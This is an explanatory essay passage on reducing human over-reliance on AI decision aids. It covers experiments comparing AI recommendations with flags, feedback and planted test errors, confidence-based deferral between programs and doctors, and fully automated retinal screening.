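
*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians. Participants read fictional crisis hotline calls about men having a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. Some participants saw an AI's recommendation for one or the other, while others saw only a flag on calls that suggested a risk of violence. The researchers deliberately biased one version of the AI to suggest the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men.

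Without the AI, participants showed no significant bias. With the biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for an African-American man as for a white man. At that ratio, clinicians who would call the police on 30% of white men would call them on about 40% of African-American men. With the biased flags, there was no significant difference by race.

The flags also had less influence when the AI was unbiased. An unbiased recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.74, while an unbiased flag multiplied them by 1.57. If clinicians would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases, a recommendation would raise that share to about 54% and a flag to about 40%. Among non-clinicians, the flags had no significant effect, so they seem to have avoided the bias by ignoring the AI.

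The clinicians' results are more encouraging, because the clinicians gave some weight to the unbiased flags and none to the biased ones. Even so, the two estimates overlap, and the calls had no agreed right answers. The experiment therefore shows that flags influence people less than recommendations do, but not that flags lead to better decisions.

Computers can tell good chess moves from bad ones. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 players from 55 countries play full games. In some games, a program showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it only flagged the moment as critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

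Players who saw the best move gained more at that moment than players who received only an alert, but then took longer over later moves and made more mistakes. Players who received only an alert made better moves both at that moment and afterwards. For experts, an alert provided more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the move, while weaker players gained less from the alert.

The program's moves were highly accurate, so the chess experiment can't show whether alerts protect people from wrong advice. But players who had been given a move were less prepared for the next one, so even correct advice can have a drawback. This would matter to a doctor who manages a patient over several days, but much less to a radiologist, whose next scan is of a different patient. Alerts also need time to work, so a pilot about to hit another aircraft needs to be told which way to turn.

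### Learning from results

People can judge a program better if they find out afterwards whether it was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) updated the 2025 reanalysis of the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. Only 10 of the 74 gave any participants the correct answer after each case. The table compares how well teams did with how well the person or the AI did alone, whichever was better.

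| Experiments | Results pooled | Team against the better of the two (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 98 | +0.12 |
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 |
| With explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 |

Only the last figure is clearly different from zero. Explanations without feedback were associated with poor teamwork, perhaps because people could not learn which explanations to trust. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

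No experiment in the set randomly assigned who received feedback, so the pattern is only a correlation. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose tasks that are easier to learn. But a typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 cases, and most researchers averaged the early cases with the later ones, which could hide any learning.

Feedback is easy to provide when the outcome is known quickly, as when a mechanic tries a repair, but a radiologist screening for breast cancer may wait years to learn that she missed one. Training on past cases with known outcomes avoids the wait. In *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), medical novices who both trained and practised with an AI diagnosed lung cancer correctly in 81% of cases, compared with 75% for those who had it only in practice. They rejected correct advice less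 often (16% against 23%), but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice. Training in which the aid visibly fails, as in the Berlin simulator, targets over-reliance more directly.

### Planted test cases

Airport security has an extreme version of the monitoring problem, because hardly any passengers carry a bomb. Some airports use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells screeners whether they caught them. This gives screeners something to find on every shift and lets their employer measure how often they find it.

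A hospital could do something similar by occasionally giving a radiologist an old scan with a wrong recommendation attached, then telling her it was a test as soon as she answered. If she caught 150 of 200 planted errors, her catch rate would be about 75%, give or take six points. If the program is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the hospital would need about 200,000 ordinary cases to collect 200 real errors.

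Planted errors also make the program look worse than it is. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. A radiologist who sees many planted failures may likewise use the program less than she should.

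Suppose planting errors raises the share of the program's real errors that a reviewer catches from 20% to 60%, but also raises the share of correct answers she overrules from 0.5% to 2%. Planting errors then reduces the total number of mistakes only if the program is wrong in more than about 3.6% of cases. She might overrule fewer correct answers if she is told how often the program really fails and how many of the errors she sees are planted.

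The planted errors also have to resemble the program's real ones. The Berlin students who had learned to notice missed alarms were no better at catching wrong diagnoses. Success at an airport would not prove that the method works here, because a screener searching a bag for a weapon is doing a different job from a doctor checking a recommendation.

### Dividing the cases

Deferral sends each case to either the machine or a person, so nobody has to decide whether to believe the machine's advice.

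A hospital can choose the dividing line by running the program on past cases with known answers, grouping the cases by the program's confidence, and comparing its errors with the doctors' errors in each group. The figures below are invented.

| Program's confidence | Cases | Program's errors | Doctors' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 600 | 3 | 18 |
| 95% to 99% | 200 | 6 | 10 |
| 80% to 95% | 120 | 12 | 9 |
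| Below 80% | 80 | 28 | 16 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 49 | 53 |

If the program decides every case in which it is at least 95% confident, it makes nine errors and the doctors make 25 on the rest. The total of 34 is well below the number either would make alone, and the doctors read 200 cases instead of 1,000. Raising the threshold to 99% gives 38 errors, and lowering it to 80% gives 37. If a missed illness is worse than a false alarm, the hospital should count it more heavily when choosing the threshold.

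Using a confidence threshold to sort cases works only if the program's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. In the quiz tournament it was a poor guide, and a threshold based on such a score would sort cases nearly at random.

A program can also give wrong answers high confidence scores. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the program then misreads 30 of the 600 cases it scores highest, instead of three. Total errors rise from 34 to 61, which is worse than having doctors read everything. No doctor sees any of the 30, and raising the confidence threshold won't help, because the program gives these cases its highest scores.

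The hospital can protect itself by having doctors read a random sample of the cases the program settles. If they read 5% of them and spot every mistake, they will normally find about five errors for every 10,000 patients who come through. After the scanner changes, they will find about 18. That increase is a clear warning, but by then the program will have misjudged about 270 extra patients. A larger sample would reveal the problem sooner but take more of the doctors' time.

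Deferral also leaves the doctors with fewer cases and a higher share of difficult ones, which should make it easier to stay alert. But they may get worse at the routine cases they no longer see, and would then be a poor replacement if the program broke down. The figures in the table hold only if the doctors' error rates stay the same, so a hospital would have to keep measuring those rates.

### Eye screening without a doctor

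Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can prevent blindness. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina and decides whether a patient needs to see an eye specialist. No doctor has to interpret the photographs, so the decision is fully automated, but only for a narrow task. The program looks only for this damage, in adults with diabetes who haven't already been diagnosed with it.

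Suppose such a program screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease, and has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It refers 90 people who are ill and 90 who are not, so specialists examine 180 people instead of 1,000 and can correct all the false alarms. Nobody reviews the 10 cases it misses, so those patients wait until their next screening.

The program finds 90% of cases, slightly fewer than the 95% a specialist finds among the patients she sees. If 100 patients have the disease and only 60 of them would ever go to a specialist, she would find 57 cases. The program would find 90 if all 100 had the photographs taken at an ordinary clinic. The argument for full automation here depends as much on reaching more patients as on accuracy.

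A narrow range also limits what the program can find. A program that checks only for diabetic eye damage will not report glaucoma, which a specialist doing the same check may notice. A clinic that treats a clear result as a full eye examination would be over-relying on the program, even if every result was correct.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Dividing the work has the strongest evidence from real patients, which comes from the Swedish breast-screening trial. But the program in that trial also helped radiologists read the scans, so the trial combined arrangements and did not measure over-reliance separately.

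Randomised experiments with professionals support both flags and deciding first, but they used only invented or past cases. The experiment on flags was much larger than the one with veterinary radiologists and found a clearer effect when the advice was bad. Deciding first has been tested more often, with mixed results and at most small gains in overall accuracy. The evidence for feedback is weaker because it relies on comparisons between different studies. Explanations have been tested many times, and the results give as much reason for concern as for using them.

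A hospital could learn more by randomly assigning half of its own radiologists to record a finding before they see the program's, then counting how many of the program's errors each group catches and how many of its correct answers each group overrules. Green's proposal for institutional oversight would require this kind of evidence before an agency relied on human checks. The test should run for months, because a radiologist who thinks carefully in the first week may be entering a quick guess by the tenth just to see the program's answer.
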